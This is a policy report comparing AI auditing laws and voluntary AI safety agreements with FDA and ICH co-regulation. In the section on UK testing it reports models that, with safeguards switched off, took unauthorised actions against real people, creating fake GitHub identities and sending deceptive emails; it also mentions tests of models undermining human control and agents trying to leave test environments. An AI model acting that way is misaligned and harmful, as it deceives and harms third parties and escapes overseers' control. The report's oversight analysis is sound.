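SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors. Under the final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for awarding this status and procedures for suspending or ending it. The criteria must consider an auditor's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. Designated organisations must report their methods and funding to the agency and the legislature each year, but the law does not require them to report what they found at particular developers.

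As it stood in June 2026, the bill would have set up a commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has no commission, and its criteria are mainly about who is fit to be an auditor, so an auditor could meet all of them and still apply a weak standard to the model.

AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits whether an AI company's controls comply with state law. From 2029, these auditors must register with the same agency and disclose their methods and any accreditations. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they must not evaluate systems they helped design, and they must state in their reports what they could not examine. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, and the auditor's employees can report misconduct without retaliation. Accountants can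 meet several of the requirements by following their profession's standards.

Earlier versions of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer could write a lenient report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. A waiting period would delay the reward for leniency and make it less certain, though it would not remove the temptation.

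The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors much clearer rights. A large developer must hire an auditor every year and show it all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may forbid note-taking or copying. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result.

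But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, and the law mostly requires the developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. That framework defines the thresholds at which the developer considers a model capable of posing a catastrophic risk. A developer that set its thresholds too high could pass the audit by following its framework. Something similar happened with MCAS, when Boeing's own judgement of the danger affected how closely anyone else examined the system. Responsible Care's certification had the same weakness.

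Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The redacted material may include information officials would need to judge a serious risk, and the law does not clearly entitle them to the full report.

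If a developer breaks its own framework, for example, the attorney general can seek up to $1m for a first violation and up to $3m for later ones. Even a $3m fine would be less than 0.6 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that must have an audit. Bad publicity from a critical report may deter developers more.

### How much an auditor can find out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. The paper describes this as the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. It recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's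 statements and examine the company as a whole.

At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so a company determined to deceive its auditors might succeed, however well qualified they are.

The paper recommends that auditors interview staff and have access to a model's internal workings, training process and governance records. Companies could protect their most sensitive information by showing it on site to only part of the audit team. Illinois's right to "materials" may not cover interviewing employees or running new tests on a model. Interviews would be especially useful because staff may know about problems that haven't reached the people who need to act on them, as Boeing's engineers did.

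Audits can also go out of date within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automated monitoring and more reviews after a major release or serious incident. An Illinois auditor who visits once a year could approve a company's controls shortly before the company releases a much more capable model.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits. This is a reason for caution about the paper's view of how many audits are needed, but less of a reason to doubt its account of what auditors cannot yet do, since describing those limits is unlikely to attract clients.

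METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how dependent an outside evaluator can be on the company it is investigating. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says METR used about $400,000 worth of free services from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as those that had carried out the attack. METR still published damaging findings, but OpenAI had already admitted its part in a public scandal. An auditor examining problems that nobody else knows about would be under less pressure to report them.

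### Safeguards for delegated checks

The government should decide for itself which systems need the closest examination, or at least approve the thresholds that companies use. The 737 MAX is good evidence for this because both Congress and the inspector general traced part of the failure to what the FAA did not know about MCAS. For AI, officials would review a developer's thresholds before an auditor checked whether the developer had followed them. Developers should also have to promptly report any change that makes an earlier assessment unreliable.

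To review those thresholds, the government would need enough technical staff of its own, who should be able to read the auditors' full reports. They could read them at the developer's offices if keeping copies were too risky. The FAA's incomplete understanding of Boeing's safety assessments shows what can go wrong when a regulator doesn't fully understand the work done on its behalf. Paying for this expertise means that delegation saves a government less money than it might appear to.

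Developers should not decide who is qualified to audit them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would have government-approved standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. SAFA, a standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also intends to qualify auditors, but that would give developers influence over who inspects them.

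The evidence for independent accreditation is less direct. Boeing's unit members came under pressure from their employer, and an outside auditor who depends on a few large clients could face similar pressure. There are so few frontier developers that losing one client might cost an auditor much of its income. Accreditation would set a minimum level of competence but would not remove this dependence. To address it, developers could pay into a common fund and an independent body could assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but nobody has yet shown which would work best for AI.

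The people who carry out the checks need protection from retaliation and a direct way to reach the government. Boeing's experience supports this but also suggests that a written policy is not enough, because reports of undue pressure continued after the FAA adopted one. Regulators should regularly interview checkers without their managers present instead of waiting for complaints.

A government should also say in advance what would make it withdraw delegated powers and what a company must do to regain them. The inspector general recommended such criteria only after the FAA had taken powers away from Boeing, and the agency had to write them while deciding whether to renew the company's authorisation. California has until 2028 to write its procedures for suspending AI auditors, and can finish them before it depends on any auditor.

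## How drug regulators and drug makers set rules and fund reviews together

From 2028, large AI developers will pay the private auditors that Illinois requires. US drug companies also pay for most of the review of their products, but the money goes to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose own scientists review the evidence and make the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) explains that a company may not market a new drug until it has shown the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. Drug companies cooperate with the FDA because they need its permission, whereas AI developers in the United States can release a model without such permission.

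### How companies and regulators write a guideline

Regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 1990 to agree on common technical requirements for new drugs. Without common requirements, a company selling a drug in all three markets may have to pay to repeat a study because one regulator wants it done differently. Every company needs regulators' approval to sell its drugs, so none can undercut the others by ignoring the requirements.

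One of these guidelines, M12, covers interactions between drugs. A drug can harm a patient by changing how quickly the body clears another drug, so companies run studies to look for this. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, M12 aims to harmonise how companies design and interpret those studies. Like every new ICH guideline, it had to go through five formal steps after ICH's management committee endorsed the project.

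| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts from companies and regulators write a draft | The whole working group, by agreement |
| 2 | The draft becomes a proposed guideline, open to comment | Regulators |
| 3 | Regulators collect comments in their own regions, and experts revise the text | Regulators |
| 4 | The guideline becomes final | Regulators |
| 5 | Each regulator puts the guideline into effect | Each regulator |

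Industry has the most influence at the first step. According to EUPATI's training course for patients, *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, the rapporteur, who leads the drafting, may come from a company, and every member of the working group has to agree on the text. A company expert can therefore delay a requirement that regulators want. From the second step onwards, regulators alone decide whether to adopt the text. They adopted the final version of M12 in 2024.

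Regulators that belong to ICH must then implement its guidelines, according to ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering association. If each country rewrote the guidelines, they would save companies very little. In 2024, ICH commissioned a study that asked both regulators and companies whether the guidelines were being implemented. EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals* reports that the two groups' answers largely agreed, and that the European authorities had not made unjustified changes. An AI collaborative could easily copy this check, although it shows only that regulators apply the guidelines, which may be too weak.

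Regulators' right to reject a draft protects the public only if they have enough experts to notice what it leaves out. Industry can supply many experts, and EFPIA, the European drug makers' association, has them in more than 30 ICH groups. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell what regulators conceded during drafting. An older article from RAPS called ICH "something of an opaque organization" because it released no minutes, transcripts or webcasts of its meetings. ICH has since become more open, and LIMSWiki's *International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use* says ICH publishes its working groups' interim reports.

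ICH later admitted regulators from outside the three founding regions. China's regulator joined in 2017, and RAPS (2021) reported that Mexico's had also joined. A regulator that joins late has to accept guidelines that others wrote, but it gets a say in later ones. Its country's companies can also use the same studies at home and abroad.

Besides safety rules, ICH maintains a standard medical vocabulary, so that a side effect has the same name in every country's records, and a common format for the documents that companies submit. These are among its most practical products. A shared vocabulary prevents the kind of confusion that arose over close encounters between aircraft near Reagan airport, and companies have little reason to oppose it.

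### Paying the FDA to decide sooner

Until the 1990s, critics of the FDA complained mainly that it took too long to approve drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying fees for reviews, and the FDA promised in return to meet performance goals that it negotiates with them. The best-known goal is to decide on 90 percent of applications within ten months, or within six for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments.

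The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average can exceed the deadline because the FDA may meet the deadline by rejecting an application, after which the company does more work and reapplies. Review times for new drugs in 2025 still closely matched the goals, according to Citeline's *US FDA Inconsistency*.

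Fees also paid for more reviewers, so the deadlines alone do not explain the faster reviews. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Because the fees and deadlines were introduced together, it is hard to tell how much the extra staff alone would have sped up reviews.

Companies now pay for most of the programme. Their share of its costs rose from 7 percent in 1993 to 75 percent in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* shows that the agency spent $1.36bn from fees and $399m from public funds on drug reviews in fiscal year 2025, so companies paid 77 percent.

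The law prevents the FDA from profiting directly from an approval. The agency pools the fees, so no company pays for its own review. About 80 percent of the money is meant to come from annual charges on drugs already on the market, and 20 percent from applications. The law fixes the total the fees should raise, and the FDA sets each fee to reach that amount, so approving another drug mostly spreads the same total over more products.

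Congress also wanted to stop fees from replacing public money. The FDA may collect them only if it spends at least as much public money on drug reviews as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. In 2025 that minimum was $288m. But the programme has grown so much since 1997 that the industry's share could keep rising without the FDA breaking this rule.

### Renewing the fees every five years

The FDA is more dependent on industry when the fees come up for renewal. The current law expires on 30 September 2027, and unless Congress renews it by then, the agency will lose its power to collect three-quarters of the programme's money. Before each renewal, the FDA and industry agree on new goals, which Congress has generally accepted unchanged.

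Companies take part in these talks directly. FDA minutes (2026) list negotiators from Pfizer, Amgen, Vertex and Bayer as well as the two main trade associations, and other FDA minutes show the two sides agreeing on the wording of the commitments. Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*, counts 127 negotiating sessions. Patient and consumer groups met the FDA separately. At their seventh meeting, scheduled for half an hour in May (FDA, 2026), officials confirmed that the talks with industry were over.

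The FDA published the proposed commitments on 14 August 2026. According to *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), by the law firm Akin, the public could comment until 16 October, and the FDA must send the final version to Congress by 15 January 2027. The new agreement would run until 2032. The public has a formal say, but only after the FDA and the companies have spent months settling the details.

The talks can cover more than the speed of reviews. The government wanted companies to pay a $10m penalty if they first tested a drug on people overseas. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported in April that negotiators had tentatively replaced this with a $2m fee reduction for companies that ran their first human trials in the United States. Most industries do not get to negotiate penalties before Congress sees them, though the original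 penalty may have been a bad idea.

Companies also use the talks to check how the FDA spends the fees they pay, which can benefit the public. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies asked why payroll spending had risen in 2025 even though the agency had cut staff. The FDA's accounts show that payroll paid from fees rose from $918m to $972m that year, and that its drug centre had filled only one of the four reviewer posts created to handle extra work.

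### Whether the deadlines made drugs less safe

In a 2008 study of this question in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They counted how many in each group later had a severe safety problem, meaning that the drug left the market for safety reasons or had to carry a boxed warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label.

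The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the results, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five boxed warnings, but said that many were missing from the FDA's records too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of percentages, from which the odds ratios below are calculated. They compare the odds of a problem in the two groups, so a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

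| | Original figures | Corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| Severe problems, approved near the deadline | 14 percent | 15 percent of 88 drugs |
| Severe problems, approved at other times | 3 percent | 5 percent of 226 drugs |
| Odds ratio | About 5.3 | About 3.4 |

The difference is large, but it depends on few drugs. About 13 drugs in the first group had severe problems, compared with the four or five expected at the other group's rate. The result can change considerably if reviewers of the data disagree about even a handful of drugs.

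In a larger follow-up analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first tested whether deadlines affected when the FDA made its decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs, the agency was about eight times as likely to approve a drug still under review in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month the chance had dropped almost twelvefold. Approvals of standard drugs peaked in the twelfth month under a twelve-month deadline, and in the tenth after the deadline moved to ten months. Neither peak existed before 1993. These patterns are strong evidence that the deadlines changed the timing of approvals.

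They then examined the safety of 337 drugs approved under the deadlines, taking account of the disease each drug treated, its priority status, the number of similar drugs and the company's experience. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of receiving a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

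The deadline may not have caused these problems, since drugs with worrying evidence may both take longer to review and be more likely to cause problems later. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at the same point in a review before deadlines existed, and they still found more problems in the first group. They suggest that hurried reviewers cut short the final discussions about labels and risk management.

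Schick, Lanthier and FDA economist Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and added those factors, the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant."

The two sides also seem to have classified drugs differently. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, said in 2008 that the agency approved the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline, but in Carpenter's corrected figures the share was only 28 percent. Some drugs go through several rounds of review, each with its own deadline, so the share may depend on which deadline one counts.

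The claim that deadlines reduced safety is therefore plausible but unproven. Schick and colleagues' result does not show that deadlines were harmless either, because a study of so few withdrawals could easily miss a real effect. Even if rushed reviews let some dangerous drugs through, the deadlines could have been worthwhile overall, since patients are also harmed by waiting for good drugs.

Carpenter and his co-authors wanted the FDA to rely more on extra staff and less on deadlines, according to Psychiatric Times. Another possible remedy is the optional one-time deadline extension in the proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032, described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). This could help with difficult drugs if reviewers can use it without embarrassment.

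### Finding problems after approval

Clinical trials are usually too small and short to reveal every danger, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approving them. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review, cites research showing that about a third of new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action. It also cites a finding that half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

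Doctors and patients can voluntarily report suspected side effects to the FDA, but many never do. Under-reporting is especially likely when the side effect is a common illness. Suppose 100,000 people take a new drug, and 1,000 of them would have had a heart attack that year anyway. If the drug doubles the risk, there will be 2,000 heart attacks, but no doctor can tell which patients would have stayed healthy without it. If doctors report 50 cases, the FDA cannot tell from the reports alone whether the drug is dangerous.

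The FDA's Sentinel system addresses this by searching health records and insurance claims. The FDA sends the same question to each organisation that holds records, and the organisations return summary results but keep the records themselves. In the example, Sentinel could compare the 100,000 patients with 100,000 similar people who took a different drug, and would find 2,000 heart attacks in one group and 1,000 in the other, even if no doctor had suspected the drug. The comparison can still mislead if the two groups differ in ways that the records do not show.

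At first, the FDA could spend companies' fees only on work up to its decision about a drug. Congress gradually allowed it to spend them on safety monitoring too, and Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VII Will Fund Pregnancy Postmarket Safety Update, Sentinel Upgrades, REMS Standardization* notes that fees now help pay for Sentinel, the FDA's safety monitoring system. FDA's *PDUFA VIII*, a record of the recent talks, shows that the agency and the companies discussed Sentinel's next version in November 2025. Drug makers thus negotiate over a system that may find faults in their own products. A new body should be able to pay for monitoring from the start, with a budget that the companies do not negotiate.

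Little evidence so far suggests that stronger monitoring has led to faster action overall. A 2007 law let the FDA demand further studies and label changes, and required it to search actively for problems. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports on a study of 560 drugs, which found no significant change in how long the FDA took to issue its first safety action on a drug. Some kinds of action came earlier. The study measured speed, so it would not show whether the FDA now catches problems it would once have missed.

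Companies may also be slow to finish the studies that the FDA requires after approval. An article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* criticised the agency's oversight of these studies, and the FDA disputed the criticism. But according to RAPS, the critics agreed that the agency had cleared much of its backlog, set deadlines and created a public database to track the studies. They also wanted the FDA to explain publicly why it released some companies from their obligations.

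### Capture or added capacity

BIO (2026), one of the trade associations that negotiate the fees, argues that they have been a great success. It says that US patients used to wait longer for new medicines than patients elsewhere, and that the United States is now routinely among the first countries to approve them. BIO has an interest in saying so, but the fall in review times supports much of its case. In 2025, fees and public money together supported the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff, and Congress alone would probably not have paid for all of them.

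Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, claims that drug companies have used the fees to take over the FDA's drug programme and push it towards more approvals. *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026), a report by the campaign group Taxpayers Protection Alliance, counters that the FDA has become more likely to reject drugs over the past ten years, even as it grew more dependent on fees.

Rising rejections are some evidence against Kennedy's claim, though weaker applications could also explain them. Companies could also influence the FDA without changing its decisions on individual drugs. Their influence on the agency's goals is clearer, because they negotiate those goals while much of its budget is at stake. An agency in that position may focus more on speed, which the companies measure, than on safety work they did not ask for.

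This suggests changing how the agency negotiates rather than abolishing the fees. Patient groups and independent scientists could join the main talks. Congress could also make the FDA's power to collect fees permanent, as it has for many of the agency's smaller fee programmes, and renegotiate only the goals every five years. Companies could still press for faster reviews, but the FDA would no longer risk losing its reviewers if the talks failed.

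### What could work for AI before there is a licence

Governments could adopt most of ICH's procedure for AI now. Developers and government testers would draft guidelines together, for example on how to test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. Governments alone would decide whether to adopt them. Common definitions of an incident and a common format for safety reports would be a good place to start. Developers already must report separately in different jurisdictions, so they would save money by preparing one report that every jurisdiction accepts.

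Charging fees does not require a licensing system. Annual charges provide most of the money for drug reviews, and Congress could similarly fund public testing by charging the largest AI developers each year, which would require a new law. Voluntary contributions would be a poor substitute, since a developer could stop paying after an unfavourable report. The law should set the total amount of fees and require a minimum level of public funding that grows with the amount of testing.

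Deadlines would work differently, because a developer that does not need approval can release its model before the testers finish. The testers' main problem would be getting enough time. An agreement could guarantee them a minimum period, with one extension if they found something serious. It should also require them to record when they finished each test, so that researchers could later check whether hurried tests missed more problems.

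A system like Sentinel would fill a gap in the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would rely on companies to report incidents. A public body could ask every developer and cloud provider the same question, such as how many times in a million runs an AI agent tried to leave its test environment. The companies would search their own logs and return only totals, so they would not have to reveal customers' data or trade secrets. Independent auditors would need to repeat some of the searches, because AI developers would be reporting on their own products, unlike the insurers that answer Sentinel's questions, which do not make the drugs.

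The FDA's power to make companies produce new evidence would be much harder to copy. If a trial leaves an important question open, the FDA can refuse to approve the drug until the company answers it. Few companies volunteered for new tests in EPA's nanomaterials programme, where they faced no penalty for refusing. Until AI developers need a licence, governments will have to pay for new studies themselves or pass laws that require them.

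## What AI companies and governments have agreed so far, and what they have kept

US developers do not need a licence to release a model, so governments have mostly had to ask for access and safeguards instead of requiring them. Since 2023 the leading companies have agreed to share information, submit models for testing and let outsiders check their controls. They have often delivered less than they promised. But in August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused valuable work, although no government is known to have ordered them to.

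| Arrangement | Parties | Access for outsiders | Companies' duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Leading developers | None | Share safety information with each other | None |
| US testing agreements (2024) | CAISI and developers | Models before and after release | Nothing binding | None |
| UK testing | UK AISI and developers | Some models before release | Nothing binding | None |
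| EU code of practice (2025) | European Commission and developers that sign | Safety documents, and outside evaluation in many cases | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Fines under the AI Act |
| US release review (August 2026) | White House and developers | Nearly finished models, for up to 30 days | Officially voluntary | None published |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six companies and the White House | An outside auditor or evaluator | Set up four layers of control | None |
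| Embedded assessors (November 2026) | OpenAI and four research organisations | Selected models, data and staff | Allow publication after redaction | None |

### Sharing information and testing models

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders cannot check whether they do. But the forum's members are few and large, so each has less reason to free-ride than most members of Responsible Care had.

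CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on testing. Developers' participation in UK AISI's testing is also voluntary. In both countries, a developer can release a model regardless of what the testers find.

The British institute has recently lost some of its access for reasons unrelated to its work. According to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, which retells a Politico report, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary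 committee that Anthropic had not given it Claude Mythos 5.1, but said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. A tester that relies on voluntary access therefore needs the developer's cooperation and, if the developer is foreign, the cooperation of the developer's home government.

Testing can also cause harm. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, UK AISI gave two models internet access and switched off important safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring, which any new testing body would need before its first test.

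### Whether the White House blocks releases

In August 2026 the White House and the largest AI companies agreed on a framework for reviewing models before release. Developers can voluntarily submit a model for up to 30 days of review, ideally when it is almost ready to launch. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risk". Models that anyone can download appear to be exempt. During the review, a company may have to limit its own employees' use of the model, which would address a gap in proposals that cover only public releases.

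The administration has not published the framework. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger federal rules, claims the government already goes beyond voluntary review. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria."

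There is good evidence that the US government has put pressure on AI companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026). Anthropic said the department had mentioned only a vague risk that the models could be compromised. Later that month, OpenAI limited its new models to a small group of partners at the White House's request. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* describes the partners as government-approved users. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step towards wider release within weeks.

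In July, two people told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the latest AI models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

ARI is right about the criteria, which remain unpublished. But the known cases are restrictions on who could use a model, and one of them applied to models that Anthropic had already released. They do not show that the government regularly prevents releases altogether. ARI's claim could still be true, because companies may have given in to requests that never became public.

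The pressure makes the voluntary review harder to judge. A developer that has seen the government cut off a rival's foreign customers may submit its next model mainly to avoid the same treatment. Its participation would then be weak evidence that it will cooperate once the pressure eases, as with companies that sign a pledge under threat.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that providers can use to show that they meet these duties. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to write a framework for managing severe risks, evaluate their models and report serious incidents. Those that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

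Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with $20bn in revenue, the maximum would be $600m, or 200 times the largest fine in the Illinois audit law. Of the arrangements in the table, the code comes closest to co-regulation with a working backstop, though the Commission has not yet shown that it is willing to use its power.

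Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, especially the rules on copyright. This suggests that a company may accept safety duties but refuse a code that also affects its access to training data. A new collaborative could avoid some refusals by keeping safety rules in a separate agreement.

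### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations.

| Assessor | Work | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Tests whether models try to undermine human control or their own safety training | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
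| Transluce | Reviews the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves |
| METR | Assesses alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Goodfire | Studies models during training to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

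The assessors have less access than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, notes that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two appear to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and is not on OpenAI's approved list. This could discourage the people assessors most need to hear from. An approved list could easily leave out someone like the Boeing engineers who saw problems with the 737 MAX.

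OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also gives them source code, training data and unfinished models where an evaluation needs them. A company has legitimate reasons to protect such material, especially from organisations that may also work for its competitors.

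But OpenAI keeps much control over what the assessors see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the company can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about the article's tone, but Apollo itself announced these restrictions. From 2028, the Illinois audit law will give auditors a stronger right to information.

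The agreements are still an improvement on what came before. The researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face spent only six days at OpenAI, whereas Apollo Research will have six people there for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo staff may publicly describe the conditions and limits of their work. Every audit agreement should include this right, because readers of a favourable report need to know what the auditor could not examine. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, also sets out the conditions Transluce staff will work under.

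Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI justified the programme by citing the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, believes the company is quietly retreating from the pledge. OpenAI could still fulfil it by widening access in later phases.

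### The White House Accord and its deadlines

Six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control that it asks companies to establish:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
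- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The design resembles financial auditing, where internal checks, outside auditors and a board committee can each catch what the others missed. Like INPO's briefings for chief executives, it also makes senior people responsible, since directors can overrule a manager who is unwilling to delay a product.

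Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to discuss carrying out the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates the White House announced afterwards.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
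| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check than many voluntary agreements, since each company will either have an auditor by the new year or not. But they mostly measure whether companies have taken the required steps. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December would have only a month before its board committee reviews compliance, so the committee would probably have to rely on the company's own staff. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves, much as Illinois developers set the thresholds in their safety frameworks.

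Companies that promise an external auditor can still give that auditor very different amounts of access. OpenAI says its embedded assessors support its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds it plausible that they satisfy the Accord. If they do, a company could comply while choosing what its auditor examines and whom the auditor interviews.

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding," but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could still become an indirect backstop, as it already is for the advertising industry's scheme. It is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that publicly claimed to have a control it lacked might be deceiving its customers. This backstop would work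 only against false claims, so a company could avoid it by promising little or by openly dropping a promise.

The Super Intelligence Force, a federal group that Trump created in October, may recommend stronger measures. It has 120 days to review AI's risks and existing laws, and has already told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

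### Scores for earlier promises

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, which published them as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Later signatories brought the total to 16. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met them.

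OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, while the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model. Companies averaged 17 percent on this promise, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The study could credit only what companies had disclosed, so a company with good security could still receive a zero. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of how they protect their most valuable assets, but without those details outsiders cannot tell a secure company from a careless one. Confidential inspection would be more useful here than publication, as INPO has shown with plants' safety records.

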